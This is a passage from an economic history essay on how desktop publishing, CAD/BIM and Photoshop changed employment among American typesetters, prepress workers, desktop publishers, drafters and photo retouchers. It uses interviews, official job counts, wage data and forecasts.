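Film strippers pieced pages together at a light table, a job several of them compared to a puzzle. In spring 1995 Theodore Lewis studied six printing firms in a midwestern state as they moved this work onto computers, and interviewed 48 people for *Impact of Technology on Work and Jobs In the Printing Industry*.

Most of the firms tried to retrain at least some of their strippers. A unionised catalogue printer with 700 workers trained them in order of seniority. A firm with 238 workers instead picked ten people for their computer literacy, and those it passed over resented it. A smaller unionised firm dismissed many strippers and hired younger people who knew computers, but kept a few experienced workers to work beside them. At another firm, only four of the eleven people in prepress had moved to electronic work, but the department's productivity had already doubled.

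Customers drove much of the change. The catalogue printer switched because customers were sending more and more of its jobs on diskettes. Elsewhere, a stripper still worked at the light table, but most of the difficulty had gone from his job. He said he now spent much of his time repairing computer output, because that was cheaper than running the job again.

The strippers disagreed about whether their knowledge still mattered. At a firm that made colour film for printers, one veteran said that a newcomer could now produce the work without understanding it. His example was trapping, in which neighbouring colours overlap slightly so that no white gap appears if the paper shifts on the press. A former stripper at the same firm, who had moved to a computer, found that his colleagues kept asking him about printing. Both could be right, because the firm needed somebody who understood trapping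 but no longer needed everyone to understand it.

Electronic work also created "preflighting", in which a technician checks a customer's files for mistakes before producing film from them. This is needed because customers do their own layout and make mistakes. Lewis's study can't show how many strippers found such work, since he chose firms at different stages of the change and mostly interviewed people who still had jobs.

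Printers then largely abandoned film. By the late 2000s, according to *Prepress Technicians and Workers*, most of the industry was sending page files directly to a platemaking machine. Designers didn't take over film stripping as they had typesetting, because there was no longer any film to strip. Some of the strippers' knowledge survived in preflighting, and programmers built much of the rest into software.

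### The counts

No official series tracks typesetters through both waves. They had their own category in the old classification, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *F736 Typesetters and Compositors* places among printing machine operators, but the summary tables often omitted it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (2000) compares occupations in 1983 and 1999 but has no line for typesetters. Neither does the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median usual weekly earnings of full-time wage and salary workers* for 1998. That table appears to list every occupation with at least 50,000 full-time employees, so typesetters had probably fallen below that number.

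The best substitute after 1985 is employment in prepress trade shops, which set type, separated colours and made plates for other companies. Joe Webb, an analyst writing for WhatTheyThink in about 2008, compared the size of these shops and of graphic design businesses with their size in 1987. The *Statistical Abstract* gives a 1998 figure for what seems to be the same industry, and *SIC 279*, a table from the employer survey, gives a similar figure, 48,540, for 1999.

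Counts of prepress technicians on employers' payrolls come from *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics for 2023. The 2025 figure, from the Bureau's *Fastest declining occupations*, also includes the self-employed. For desktop publishers, the table uses the 2002 employer survey and three editions of the careers handbook entry *Desktop Publishers*, one from the late 2000s, one from the early 2010s, and the Bureau's current one.

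The early figures for designers cover only the broad official group. *Occupational winners and losers* (Leon, 1982) covers 1972 to 1980, and the *Statistical Abstract* covers 1983 to 1999.

| Group counted | Year | Number | Source | Comparable with the row above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typographical union members | 1970 | 112,001 | Alicia Patterson Foundation | First figure |
| Typographical union members | 1982 | 77,148 | Alicia Patterson Foundation | Yes |
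| Prepress trade shop employees | 1987 | 70,000 | WhatTheyThink | No, different group |
| Prepress trade shop employees | 1998 | 50,000 | U.S. Census Bureau | Roughly |
| Prepress trade shop employees | About 2008 | 25,000 | WhatTheyThink | Roughly |
| Prepress technicians, full-time, household survey | 2000 | 57,000 | FRED | No, different group |
| Prepress technicians, full-time, household survey | 2025 | 6,000 | FRED | Yes, but a very small sample |
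| Prepress technicians, payroll | 2002 | 89,370 | *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* | No, different survey |
| Prepress technicians, payroll | 2005 | 72,050 | *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* | Yes |
| Prepress technicians, payroll | 2023 | 23,590 | Bureau of Labor Statistics | **Classification break** |
| Prepress technicians, all jobs | 2025 | 24,700 | Bureau of Labor Statistics | No, adds the self-employed |
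| Desktop publishers, all jobs | 1998 | 26,000 | U.S. Census Bureau | No, different group |
| Desktop publishers, payroll | 2002 | 34,280 | *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* | **Classification break** |
| Desktop publishers, all jobs | 2006 | 32,000 | *Desktop Publishers* | No, adds the self-employed |
| Desktop publishers, all jobs | 2010 | 22,600 | *Desktop Publishers* | Yes |
| Desktop publishers, all jobs | 2025 | 4,600 | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Yes |
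| All designers | 1972 | 110,000 | Leon | No, different group |
| All designers | 1980 | 193,000 | Leon | Yes |
| All designers | 1983 | 393,000 | U.S. Census Bureau | **Classification break** |
| All designers | 1999 | 722,000 | U.S. Census Bureau | Yes, with small changes in 1992 |
| Graphic design firms' employees and freelancers | 1987 | 56,000 | WhatTheyThink | No, different group |
| Graphic design firms' employees and freelancers | About 2008 | 163,000 | WhatTheyThink | Yes |

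Typesetters vanished by the title test, because they had their own category before 2000 and have none now. The wider prepress occupation's payroll fell by about 74 per cent between 2002 and 2023. The full decline was larger, because most typesetting firms had closed long before 2002.

The change in classification makes even that figure uncertain. In the mid-2000s officials counted "job printers", who handled both prepress and presswork in small shops, as a separate occupation, with 50,580 employees in May 2005. The handbook's 2006 total for prepress was 71,000 jobs without them and 119,000 with them. Prepress had lost 65 per cent of its jobs by 2025 measured from the lower total, or 79 per cent measured from the higher one.

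The household survey suggests a steeper fall, from 57,000 full-time workers in 2000 to 6,000 in 2025, but its yearly figures are erratic. They rose from 33,000 to 51,000 between 2006 and 2007, and from 14,000 to 27,000 between 2018 and 2019, and nothing in the trade explains either rise. Averaging three years at each end gives a fall from about 53,000 to 10,000, or 81 per cent. The survey also shows fewer than half as many prepress workers as employers report. Part-time work explains only a little of the gap, since about one prepress worker in eight was part-time in 2006.

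### The desktop publisher

Software also created the occupation of desktop publishing specialist. About 26,000 Americans held this job in 1998, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics ranked it fifth among the fastest-growing occupations. The bureau expected 44,000 jobs by 2008, a rise of 73 per cent.

The growth had stopped by May 2005, when employers had 29,910 desktop publishers on their payrolls, down from 34,280 in 2002. The handbook that followed cut the forecast to 1 per cent growth between 2006 and 2016, which was still far too high. Only 4,600 jobs remained in 2025, 86 per cent fewer than in 2006, and self-employed people held a fifth of them. The occupation therefore vanished under the four-fifths rule, although it still has an official title.

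*Desktop Publishers* gave the main reason for the decline when there were still more than 30,000 jobs: people in other occupations were learning to use the software as part of their regular work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a further 14 per cent fall between 2025 and 2035 for the same reason, with graphic designers, web designers and editors taking over the work. It also expects organisations to print less.

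Desktop publishers first got work because they could use programs that most office workers couldn't. As the programs became cheaper and easier to use, designers could lay out pages themselves instead of explaining the layout to a desktop publisher, just as earlier designers had become able to set type themselves instead of sending copy to a typesetter. In 1998 the Bureau of Labor Statistics listed desktop publishing among the jobs that needed long-term on-the-job training. It now says that a new employee needs about a month of training, usually after a two-year college degree.

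Growth in a software-related job does not prove that the software complements the job. At the time of the 1998 forecast, software was raising demand for desktop publishers, but within a few years it was reducing that demand.

The totals for desktop publishers and designers also can't all be counted as new jobs, because some were old jobs under another title. In the late 2000s the handbook listed "typographers" and "compositors" among the other names for desktop publishers.

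### Did design replace the lost jobs?

By Webb's figures, prepress trade shops lost 45,000 workers between 1987 and about 2008, while graphic design gained 107,000, more than twice as many. Webb says that graphic design more than tripled, but by his own numbers it grew to 2.9 times its earlier size.

Most of that gain was in freelancers, whose number rose from about 4,000 to 90,000. Some may have worked only part of the year, and Webb doesn't give their hours. Graphic design firms grew only from 52,000 to 73,000 employees, and those 21,000 new jobs replaced less than half of those lost at trade shops. Webb's figures also leave out designers employed by companies in other industries and compositors employed by newspapers and printers. Counting them could raise or lower the net change in jobs.

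More broadly, Webb points out that printing lost 230,000 jobs in ten years and that publishing, design and advertising together gained more than 250,000 over twenty, which he calls a curious match. The similar totals are weak evidence that one group of jobs replaced the other, because the periods differ and, as he acknowledges, the gains include everyone in publishing and advertising, such as sales staff and accountants.

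The number of designers was already growing quickly before desktop publishing existed, which raises another doubt about how much of their growth came from software. Leon found that the number of designers of all kinds rose by 75 per cent between 1972 and 1980, or about 7 per cent a year. Between 1983 and 1999 it rose by 84 per cent, or about 4 per cent a year. Most designers in 1972 worked for manufacturers, so these figures are a poor guide to graphic designers in particular. Still, Leon found that much of the growth before 1980 came in professional and business services, and designers would probably have gained jobs in the 1990s even if they had kept sending their type out to be set.

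Designers earned more than the workers whose tasks they took over. In 1998 full-time designers of all kinds earned a median of $635 a week, compared with $495 for printing machine operators, though most of those operators ran presses. In 2025 the median graphic designer on a payroll earned $62,960 a year, compared with $55,290 for the median desktop publisher and $48,690 for the median prepress technician.

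Those medians overstate design's pay advantage. Graphic designers typically need a bachelor's degree, so part of the gap reflects education. The wage survey also leaves out the self-employed, who made up more than half of Webb's graphic designers.

In 2002 prepress technicians and desktop publishers earned almost the same, at medians of $14.98 and $15.20 an hour. By 2025 desktop publishers earned 14 per cent more, perhaps because the few who remained were unusually experienced. The median prepress technician that year also earned 4 per cent less than the median American employee. The premium that printing workers earned in 1950 has gone, although that premium was measured against manufacturing alone.

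According to *American Graphic Design in the 1990s* (2019), designers saw their new freedom as a liberation from constraint, routine and hierarchy, while print workers faced deskilling and a faster pace of work. This contrast does not show whether many typesetters became designers.

### Software or the decline of print?

Printing declined after the late 1990s, so some prepress jobs would have disappeared even without page-layout software. The earlier years are therefore the best test of the software's effect. By Webb's figures, employment in commercial printing rose from about 600,000 in 1987 to almost 830,000 in mid-1998. Over roughly the same period, employment in prepress trade shops fell from 70,000 to 50,000, a loss that a shortage of printing work can't explain.

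Press operators are a second comparison, because they depended on the same printed products but had no layout work for designers to take. They held about 199,000 jobs in 2002 and, according to the *National Employment Matrix*, about 198,000 in 2006. Over the same period, the number of prepress technicians fell by about a fifth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expected demand for printed material to grow at that time, and attributed the prepress losses to software.

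The two causes later become hard to separate. In *Technology Reduces Employment in the Printing Industry*, Rooney (2017), an Oregon state economist, attributed the fall in printing jobs since the late 1990s to both competition from new media and machines that needed fewer workers. A printing trade association, which has an obvious reason to deny that customers are leaving, preferred the second explanation. Its spokesman conceded a loss of 44,000 jobs between 2010 and 2018 in Printing Impressions' *Bureau of Labor Statistics Decision to Stop Tracking Printing Industry*, but attributed it to productivity rather than weaker demand.

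Data USA's *Printing press operators* shows that the number of press operators fell by 30 per cent between 2014 and 2024. Over the same decade, the number of full-time prepress workers in the household survey fell by about half, using three-year averages. If prepress would also have shrunk by 30 per cent without layout software, the decline of print accounts for more than half of the fall in prepress. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and it probably overstates the effect of print's decline, because press operators also lost work to better presses.

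Webb argues that desktop publishing, more than the internet, caused print's decline, because it made all kinds of content cheaper to produce and so helped new media grow. If he is right, the causes shouldn't be separated, because the same software first took typesetters' work and later helped shrink the market for what they had produced.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects similar job losses across the printing trades. Between 2025 and 2035, it projects that employment will fall by 15 per cent among prepress technicians and by 17.5 per cent among the workers who bind and finish printed products, whose jobs designers never took over.

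## Drafting: did cheaper drawings create enough demand for drafters?

Drafters lost jobs to software later and more slowly than typesetters did. The household survey counted 273,000 American drafters in 1983, 235,000 in 1999 and 118,000 in 2025. Over those 42 years, the number of architects and engineers, who give drafters their work, rose by 77 per cent. Cheaper drawings may have created some demand, but not enough to keep the same number of drafters employed.

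### What CAD changed at the drawing board

Drafting by hand involved a lot of copying. The elevations and details had to match the plan, so if the architect moved a wall, the drafter had to correct every sheet that showed it, either by erasing the old lines or by tracing the unchanged parts onto a new sheet.

*Programmable Automation Technologies* (1984), a chapter of a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), describes the basic functions of early CAD. An operator could copy, move, resize or rotate part of a drawing, so a drafter working on a façade with 200 identical windows had to draw only one. The system also kept a library of standard shapes, and the operator could call up an old design and edit it instead of starting again.

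| Task | Effect of CAD |
|---|---|
| Tracing and copying sheets | Removed, because a plotter draws a fresh copy from the stored file |
| Lettering by hand | Removed, because the drafter types the notes |
| Drawing repeated features | Much faster |
| Revising a drawing | Much faster, though the drafter still had to find every sheet affected |
| Dimensioning | Faster, because the program measures the line, but the drafter still chooses which dimensions the builder needs |
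| Drawing an unusual shape | Sometimes slower, because the operator had to build it from the system's stock of lines and curves |
| Interpreting sketches and adding construction details | Stayed |

The OTA found comparisons in which CAD ranged from half as fast as manual methods to 100 times as fast, though two to six times as fast was typical. A small Connecticut firm that designed moulds for plastic parts reported working about twice as fast with CAD.

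The savings came mainly in detailing, revising and testing designs, according to another chapter of the report, *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* (1984). Detailing and revising were a large part of a drafter's job but a small part of an architect's, so the same program saved drafters a larger share of their time.

### Drawings that come from the model

A two-dimensional CAD drawing is still a set of lines. A door appears as a gap and an arc on the plan and as a rectangle on the elevation, and the file doesn't record that these are the same door. If the architect moves the door, the drafter has to correct both drawings.

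In building information modelling (BIM), a door is a single object in a three-dimensional model, with a position, a size and a material. The program produces a floor plan by slicing through the model horizontally and an elevation by viewing it from the side. It can also count and list the doors for the builder. Moving a door in the model therefore updates the plan, the elevation and the list.

Somebody still has to build the model, choose which views to print, and draw details too small to be worth modelling, such as the joint between a window frame and a brick wall. But BIM removes much of the work of checking one sheet against another. It also lets architects revise the drawings in the same step as the design, much as designers who chose type on a screen no longer had to send it out for setting. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Drafters* (2026) describes architects, engineers, drafters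 and construction managers working on the same model.

Manufacturers could skip some drawings. By 1984 a CAD system could produce a tape that guided a machine tool, so machinists spent less time interpreting plans. *Programmable Automation Technologies* describes how Boeing's designers rearranged seats, galleys and lavatories on a screen, and the system generated instructions for the machines that drilled and assembled the floor panels.

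### Drafters, architects and engineers since 1983

The 1983 and 1999 figures below come from the household survey under the old classification. The 2025 figures come from the same survey, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, but use a newer classification. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | 1983 | 1999 | 2025 (after the break) |
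|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters | 273,000 | 235,000 | 118,000 |
| Architects | 103,000 | 194,000 | 254,000 |
| Engineers | 1,572,000 | 2,081,000 | 2,712,000 |
| Drafters per 100 architects and engineers | 16.3 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| Drafters needed at the 1983 ratio | 273,000 | 371,000 | 483,000 |

Drafting lost 14 per cent of its jobs between 1983 and 1999, so at that point it still counted as having held. By 2025 it had lost 57 per cent and counted as having shrunk. These figures probably understate the decline, because 1983 came just after a recession in which unemployment averaged 9.3 per cent for a year, and there may have been more drafters before it.

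The ratio of drafters to architects and engineers can be used to roughly separate growth in demand from everything else. If it had stayed at 16.3 drafters per hundred, growth in the number of architects and engineers would have added 98,000 drafting jobs by 1999. The fall in the ratio removed 136,000, for a net loss of 38,000.

The growth of electronics doesn't explain the fall in the ratio. Many engineers, including many in electronics, never needed a drafter, so hiring more of them could lower the ratio even if drawing offices didn't change. But the proportional fall is slightly larger among architects, civil engineers and mechanical engineers, who depend most on drawings. For every hundred of them, there were 47.6 drafters in 1983, 28.6 in 1999 and 9.8 in 2025.

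Between 1983 and 1999 the number of engineering technicians other than drafters rose by 34 per cent, almost the same as the 32 per cent rise in engineers. Employers were therefore not cutting back on assistants in general. Drafters were the exception, which suggests that something specific to drawing reduced demand for them. The contrast is weaker after 1999. The nearest equivalent count of other technicians had fallen by about 30 per cent by 2025, although the change in classification may account for some of that.

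### Faster drafters or engineers who draw?

A falling ratio can mean that each drafter serves more engineers, or that engineers do more of the drawing. Let q be the amount of drawing each architect or engineer needs, measured in hours of hand drafting. Let s be the share of it that goes to drafters, and a the number of hand-drafting hours that a drafter with software can do in one hour. Then, apart from a constant for the length of the working year,

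drafters per architect or engineer = q × s ÷ a

Between 1983 and 1999 the left-hand side fell to 63 per cent of its starting value. If q and s stayed the same, a 58 per cent rise in drafters' productivity would explain the whole fall, even if engineers did no more drawing than before. That rise is modest by the OTA's figures. If drawing took up half of a drafter's day and CAD tripled its speed, the drafter would do 50 per cent more work overall.

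Suppose instead that CAD doubled each drafter's output. Then q × s must have risen by 27 per cent. If drafters kept all the work, each architect or engineer requested 27 per cent more drawing. If drafters' share fell to 70 per cent, each architect or engineer generated 81 per cent more drawing, and did 30 per cent of the total themselves or sent it elsewhere.

The employment figures fit both versions. The elasticity of demand was below 1 if drafters kept doing all the drawing, but it could have been above 1 if enough of that work went to other people. To choose between them, a researcher would need to know how many drawings firms produced and who made them.

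In describing the job, the Bureau of Labor Statistics says that CAD and BIM make drafters more productive and also let engineers and architects do many tasks that drafters used to do. It doesn't say how much each effect matters. Growth in the number of architects and engineers is also an imperfect measure of demand, because cheaper drawings may have created some of their jobs by making more projects worth designing.

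### What forecasters expected

In 1984, forecasters at the OTA expected CAD to reduce demand for drafters unless design activity grew substantially, but they did not predict that drafters would disappear. They expected employers' habit of retraining existing drafters to sustain demand "for quite some time". They also saw that engineers would have less reason to hand drawing to a specialist as terminals became more common and easier to use.

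This was a good forecast, although it gave no numbers and the word "unless" made it hard to prove wrong. Design activity did grow, judging by the number of architects and engineers, and drafters' jobs fell only slowly until 1999. The later, steeper decline also fits the prediction about terminals.

The chapter also cites the opposite effect at Tupperware, which hired more drafters after adopting CAD because the department could produce more. But growth at one firm doesn't necessarily mean growth across the trade. A research centre in the same chapter hired technicians as "CAD/CAM operators" instead of paying outside firms for drafting, so its new jobs presumably took some work away from those firms.

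In the 1990s, the tasks in drafting and design changed much more than the number of jobs did. *Automation and the Design Process* (Giordano, 1992) suggested that this work might see the most far-reaching changes of any automated work, and by the end of the decade most of its tasks no longer involved a pencil.

Alpert and Auyer (2003), in *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections*, report that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected operators, fabricators and labourers to account for 1 per cent of all job growth between 1988 and 2000. They accounted for nearly 9 per cent, mainly because automation reduced demand for them less than the bureau had assumed. The bureau's projection for architects was much closer, at 107,000 jobs for 2000 against an actual 105,000.

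### Pay and the current projection

The median drafter earned $68,090 in May 2025, 34 per cent more than the median American employee. The median graphic designer earned less, $62,960, though designers typically need a four-year degree and drafters a two-year one. Electrical and electronics drafters earned the most, at $76,870, and architectural and civil drafters earned $66,150.

High pay in a shrinking trade may partly reflect which workers have left it. Software eliminated tracing and simple copying, which were junior work, so the median drafter was probably more skilled than before.

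The official estimate, which combines payroll jobs with self-employment, is 180,200 drafters in 2025, far more than the household survey's figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 181,400 for 2035, a rise of 1 per cent. It expects architectural and civil drafters to gain 5 per cent, because employers use them more in the early stages of design, while mechanical drafters lose 6 per cent and electrical and electronics drafters lose 3 per cent. It still expects about 14,400 openings a year, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation.

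Recent experience is a reason to doubt the projected growth. The previous edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Drafters* put employment at 192,100 in 2024 and projected 191,500 for 2034. A year later, the estimate of current employment was 6 per cent lower. Over the last three editions, the forecast has gone from a 1 per cent fall to no change to a 1 per cent rise, but because the latest forecast has a lower starting figure, the bureau now expects about 10,000 fewer drafters in the mid-2030s than it did in the previous edition.

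### Why drafting outlasted typesetting

Technical knowledge is part of the explanation. Drafters use their knowledge of building techniques to add details to an architect's plans, and they specify dimensions and materials. Some specialise in steel, wood or reinforced concrete. An office manager could produce a passable newsletter with PageMaker but not safe bridge plans with AutoCAD, because AutoCAD doesn't supply the building code or the strength of the steel.

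But this knowledge protects drafters only from competitors who lack it, and architects and engineers also know the codes and materials, often better than drafters do. Many of typesetters' customers knew nothing about type and were content with rough results, so anyone with a computer could compete for the work. Drafters faced fewer potential competitors, though well-qualified ones.

Architects and engineers cost more to employ, which gave them a reason to delegate. Suppose an architect's hour costs w times as much as a drafter's, and the architect takes k times as long over a drawing that takes the drafter t minutes. Delegating also takes h minutes of the architect's time, for explaining the work and checking it. Handing the drawing over is cheaper when

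h < (k − 1/w) × t

In 2024 the median architect earned $46.49 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Architects*, and the median drafter earned $31.44, so the ratio of their pay, w, was about 1.48. If the architect draws as fast as the drafter (k = 1), an hour's drawing is worth delegating only if the architect can explain and check it in less than 19 minutes. If better software cuts the drawing time to 15 minutes for both of them, that limit falls to about 5 minutes. The drafter's lower pay still saves money, but it saves less on each drawing as drawing gets quicker.

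Typesetting had a pay gap too. In 2025 the median graphic designer earned 29 per cent more than the median prepress technician, while the median architect earned 46 per cent more than the median drafter, and the median electrical engineer 84 per cent more. The wider gap in drafting could have slowed the transfer of drawing work to architects and engineers, but it can't be the main reason that typesetting vanished and drafting didn't.

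Construction supported demand for drafters more directly. Architectural and civil drafters held 58 per cent of drafting jobs in 2025, and demand for buildings and roads didn't move to the internet as demand for printed pages did. But the number of drafters fell even while the number of architects nearly doubled, so a larger market for design can explain only why drafting didn't lose more jobs.

CAD spread slowly, which delayed its effect on drafters. At the end of 1983 the United States had about 32,000 CAD workstations, according to *Programmable Automation Technologies*. Even if only drafters had used them, there would have been just one for every eight or nine drafters. A standard system cost about $500,000, although smaller ones were appearing for under $100,000 and a few for as little as $10,000.

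The high price of CAD may also have protected drafters' jobs. A firm that had spent half a million dollars on a few terminals had good reason to keep practised operators at them all day, and retraining its own drafters was an obvious way to get them. Once every engineer had a computer that could run CAD, firms no longer had that reason, so cheaper software could have reduced the number of drafting jobs.

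The timing is consistent with this. The number of drafters fell by about 0.9 per cent a year between 1983 and 1999, and by about 2.6 per cent a year between 1999 and 2025. The second period spans the classification break, so the decline may have accelerated less than it appears. Still, delay seems to explain the trade's condition in 1999 better than its survival in 2025, four decades after CAD reached the personal computer.

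### Work that moved abroad or changed its title

Some drafting jobs may have disappeared from American counts because the work moved abroad. A firm can send a CAD file anywhere. In the early 1980s, four Lockheed companies were already exchanging CAD models by satellite, and a Lockheed official expected to design at one plant, program at another and manufacture at a third. Vault warns that sending CAD work abroad may reduce employment for drafters, but it gives no figures. Any such loss would lower the ratio of drafters to engineers even if engineers had not taken over any drawing.

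Vault also says that CAD is becoming easy enough for more people outside the trade to use, while drafters increasingly do work that once belonged to engineers and architects. If so, some of the apparent decline in drafters may reflect a change of job title. A drafter who takes on design work and is promoted to "designer" is no longer counted as a drafter, even if they still work in the same drawing office.

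The official figures for 2025 hint at this. The household survey found 79,000 drafters outside architecture and civil engineering, close to the official estimate of 76,200 jobs. But it found only 39,000 architectural and civil drafters, compared with an official estimate of 104,100 jobs. It also found 254,000 architects, about twice the official 2024 estimate of 123,600 jobs.

The mismatch may arise partly because people who draw in architects' offices describe themselves to interviewers as architects, while their employers report them as drafters. This could explain only part of it, because the survey has about 130,000 extra architects and only 65,000 missing drafters. Chance may also play a part, since 39,000 workers represent roughly twenty respondents a month. Using the official estimate of 180,200 drafters instead raises the 2025 ratio from 4.0 to 6.1 per hundred architects and engineers,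 still well under half of the 1983 figure.

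## Photo retouching: does a skill keep its value when everyone has the tool?

Retouchers once needed a steady hand and good judgment about how a picture should look. Software made the manual skill almost worthless. The judgment stayed in demand, but photographers and designers could now retouch their own pictures. The closest official job category has lost more than 90% of its American jobs since 2002, but most of those jobs were in photo processing, and no official series counts digital retouchers separately.

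### Bleach, dye and lacquer

Manning, a London retoucher who first used an airbrush as an apprentice in 1964, worked on photographic prints glued to board. He lightened an area with iodine and water, stopped the reaction with developer, washed and blotted the print five or six times, and dried it with a hair dryer. Then he put detail back with dye and a fine brush, or with sprayed paint. To protect the rest of the picture, he covered the print with adhesive film and cut a window over the area he was retouching, using only the weight of the scalpel blade to avoid marking the surface underneath.

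One photograph he retouched showed a person holding a glass of beer. He bleached out a ring and redrew the skin, tidied the cuticles, and lightened a cardigan so that the handle of the glass stood out. He lowered the foam by painting in more of the tie, shirt and cardigan behind it, and removed dark reflections so that the beer looked clearer.

Clients who wanted the best colour ordered dye transfer prints, which a laboratory made by laying down one dye at a time. Ctein, who made them, explains that retouchers could use the same dyes as the print, so a good repair was invisible. More than fifty years ago, a single custom print cost $150, according to Carroll in *The Last Dye Transfer Printer in Captivity*.

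At a printing works, retouchers mostly corrected colour. *The Retouching Room*, by Try, describes the job at Sun Printers, a British magazine printer where he worked from 1947 to 1989. The camera department photographed each picture through coloured filters to make four black-and-white negatives, one for each ink. The retoucher judged how much of each ink every area needed, painted lacquer over the parts he wanted to keep, and bathed the rest in a chemical that reduced the tone. He had to know, for example, that a density of 0.5 in yellow and 0.4 in red would print as flesh colour.

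Colour scanners then took over most of this correction. On urgent jobs, scanner operators finished up to twelve pages by midnight, and three or four retouchers cleaned them up in about two hours. The same work had previously taken a retoucher several days. Sun Printers employed about 100 qualified retouchers before the scanners and later needed about six.

Try doesn't date the fall, but he left the year before Photoshop went on sale, so desktop software probably played no part in it. Typesetters had also lost jobs to machines inside the trade before their customers bought computers. Sun Printers was only one firm, and new jobs for scanner operators must have offset some of its losses.

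### The million-dollar machine

The electronic retouching systems of the 1980s could change what a picture showed as well as its colours. Brand, Kelly and Kinney described the two main ones, Scitex from Israel and Chromacom from West Germany, in the July 1985 issue of *Whole Earth Review*. A Chromacom cost more than $1 million, and such systems cost hundreds of dollars an hour to run.

Its most useful function was cloning. Two cursors moved across the picture together, and the second painted whatever lay under the first. An operator could remove four hikers by covering them with sky and mountain copied from an inch away.

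For the magazine's cover, a Chromacom operator added flying saucers to a San Francisco street. The job took six hours, two of them for scanning, so even at $200 an hour it would have cost $1,200. The cover designer, a painter, was off sick, and Brand thought the illusion would have been better with the designer there, because painters had been faking distance and perspective for centuries.

Hand methods could still compete. *Time* magazine's chief of operations told Kelly that the Scitex was excellent for moving things around, but he preferred to adjust colour by dot etching, the printer's old chemical method, which he found easier and thought gave better quality.

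The high price of electronic retouching limited who bought it. Kelly (2008), in *The End of Video as Evidence of Anything*, recalls that it required a dedicated computer and a trained operator, so it was used mostly for fashion pictures and magazine covers. Companies with money also found other uses for it, and one Ohio bank had a rival's name, in letters 13 feet tall, removed from a photo of the city skyline in its 1984 annual report.

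Expensive machines also protected the pay of the people who could run them. In television, independent operators of the Paintbox, a graphics computer that cost $250,000, earned $500 an hour, according to TV Tech's *How Quantel’s Paintbox Revolutionized TV Graphics 40 Years Ago*. They were scarce because hardly anyone could learn the machine without working for a company that owned one. Some of their pay therefore came from having had access to a Paintbox, and a cheap program would eliminate that part even if good work remained just as hard to do.

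### What Photoshop changed

Photoshop, released in 1990, made retouching faster and easy to undo, and left the original picture unharmed, as Museums Victoria notes. A retoucher working on a print could ruin it with one slip of the scalpel, but a beginner using Photoshop could undo a mistake and try again, losing only time. Equipment also became cheaper. By late 2006, according to CreativePro, a $1,000 scanner with modern software could do far more than a $200,000 scanner from 1980.

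Some designers doubted that they could take over colour work. A writer in the design magazine Eye (1991) explained that when a colour proof looked wrong, the best instruction for the printer's colour house was to match the transparency. The staff there had spent years learning how to do that, and the writer wondered why salesmen were promising that designers would soon do it at their desks.

The writer was right that most designers lacked this knowledge. But digital cameras later removed the need to scan film, and with it the people who corrected the pictures, so some of the colour correctors' work was no longer done by anyone. According to PrintWeek's *The art of repro in the digital world*, scanner operators used to improve images routinely, but people now wrongly assume that a photograph is ready to print when it leaves the camera.

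Skill in bleaching, mixing dyes, cutting masks and controlling an airbrush lost nearly all its commercial use. Dye transfer printing had largely disappeared by 2000, according to *The Dye Transfer Color Print Process* in Optics & Photonics News. Judgement about colour, light and anatomy remained commercially useful. Photoshop made it easy to darken a shadow or narrow an arm, but the user still had to see where the light was coming from and where the muscle should be.

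Pascal Dangin, a New York retoucher who worked for leading fashion photographers, built a business on such judgements. In WNYC Studios' *The Master of Photographic Perfection*, the journalist Lauren Collins described watching him retouch pictures of a famous actress. He altered her neck and eyes and removed the veins from her feet, but kept her crooked bottom teeth so that she would still look like herself. When grunge was in fashion, he spent hours deciding which wrinkle to leave in a picture. Collins wrote in a magazine profile, quoted by Popular Photography (2008), that clients paid for "his eye, and his mind, as much as for his hand".

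### What the job counts cover

The official title closest to retoucher was "photographic process worker", which also covered airbrush artists, people who coloured portraits, and spotters, who removed specks from prints. In *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, employers reported 27,360 of them. Only 9 per cent worked for printers, design firms, or publishers of newspapers, books and directories. Those at printers averaged $17.45 an hour, compared with $11.07 for the whole occupation, so many of the skilled retouchers may have worked there.

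Officials later merged this title with that of photo-processing machine operators, who numbered 52,290 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*. The later figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* (2011), its data for 2020, and its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* (2023), all of which exclude the self-employed.

| Year | Process workers and machine operators on payrolls | Change since 2002 |
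|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 79,650 (two titles added together) | |
| 2011 | 50,570 | −37% |
| 2020 | 8,880 | −89% |
| 2023 | 5,770 | −93% |

The merged occupation vanished under the four-fifths rule, but this is weak evidence about retouchers. In 2011, 57 per cent of the occupation's workers were in general merchandise, department, and health and personal care stores, where most of them presumably printed customers' snapshots. Digital cameras and phones would have removed that work regardless of what happened to retouching. O*NET OnLine's *Photographic Process Workers and Processing Machine Operators* rates retouching negatives or prints as the least important task in the job, at 49 out of 100.

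Official forecasters misjudged how quickly film would disappear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Photographic Process Workers and Processing Machine Operators*, in the 2004–05 careers handbook, predicted slow job growth to 2012 because casual photographers would keep using film. The 2008–09 edition predicted that the two occupations would shrink from 73,000 jobs in 2006 to 40,000 in 2016, with losses of 36 per cent among process workers, who did the more delicate work, and 50 per cent among machine operators. The merger of the two occupational categories makes it impossible to check whether the delicate work held up better.

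The remaining jobs pay relatively well in New York, the centre of American fashion and advertising. In 2011 the state's workers in this occupation earned 21 per cent more than the national average for the job. By 2023 they earned 70 per cent more than the national average, but their number had fallen from 3,610 to 290. These figures are consistent with the shop work disappearing and a few specialists remaining, although the survey doesn't record what those 290 people did.

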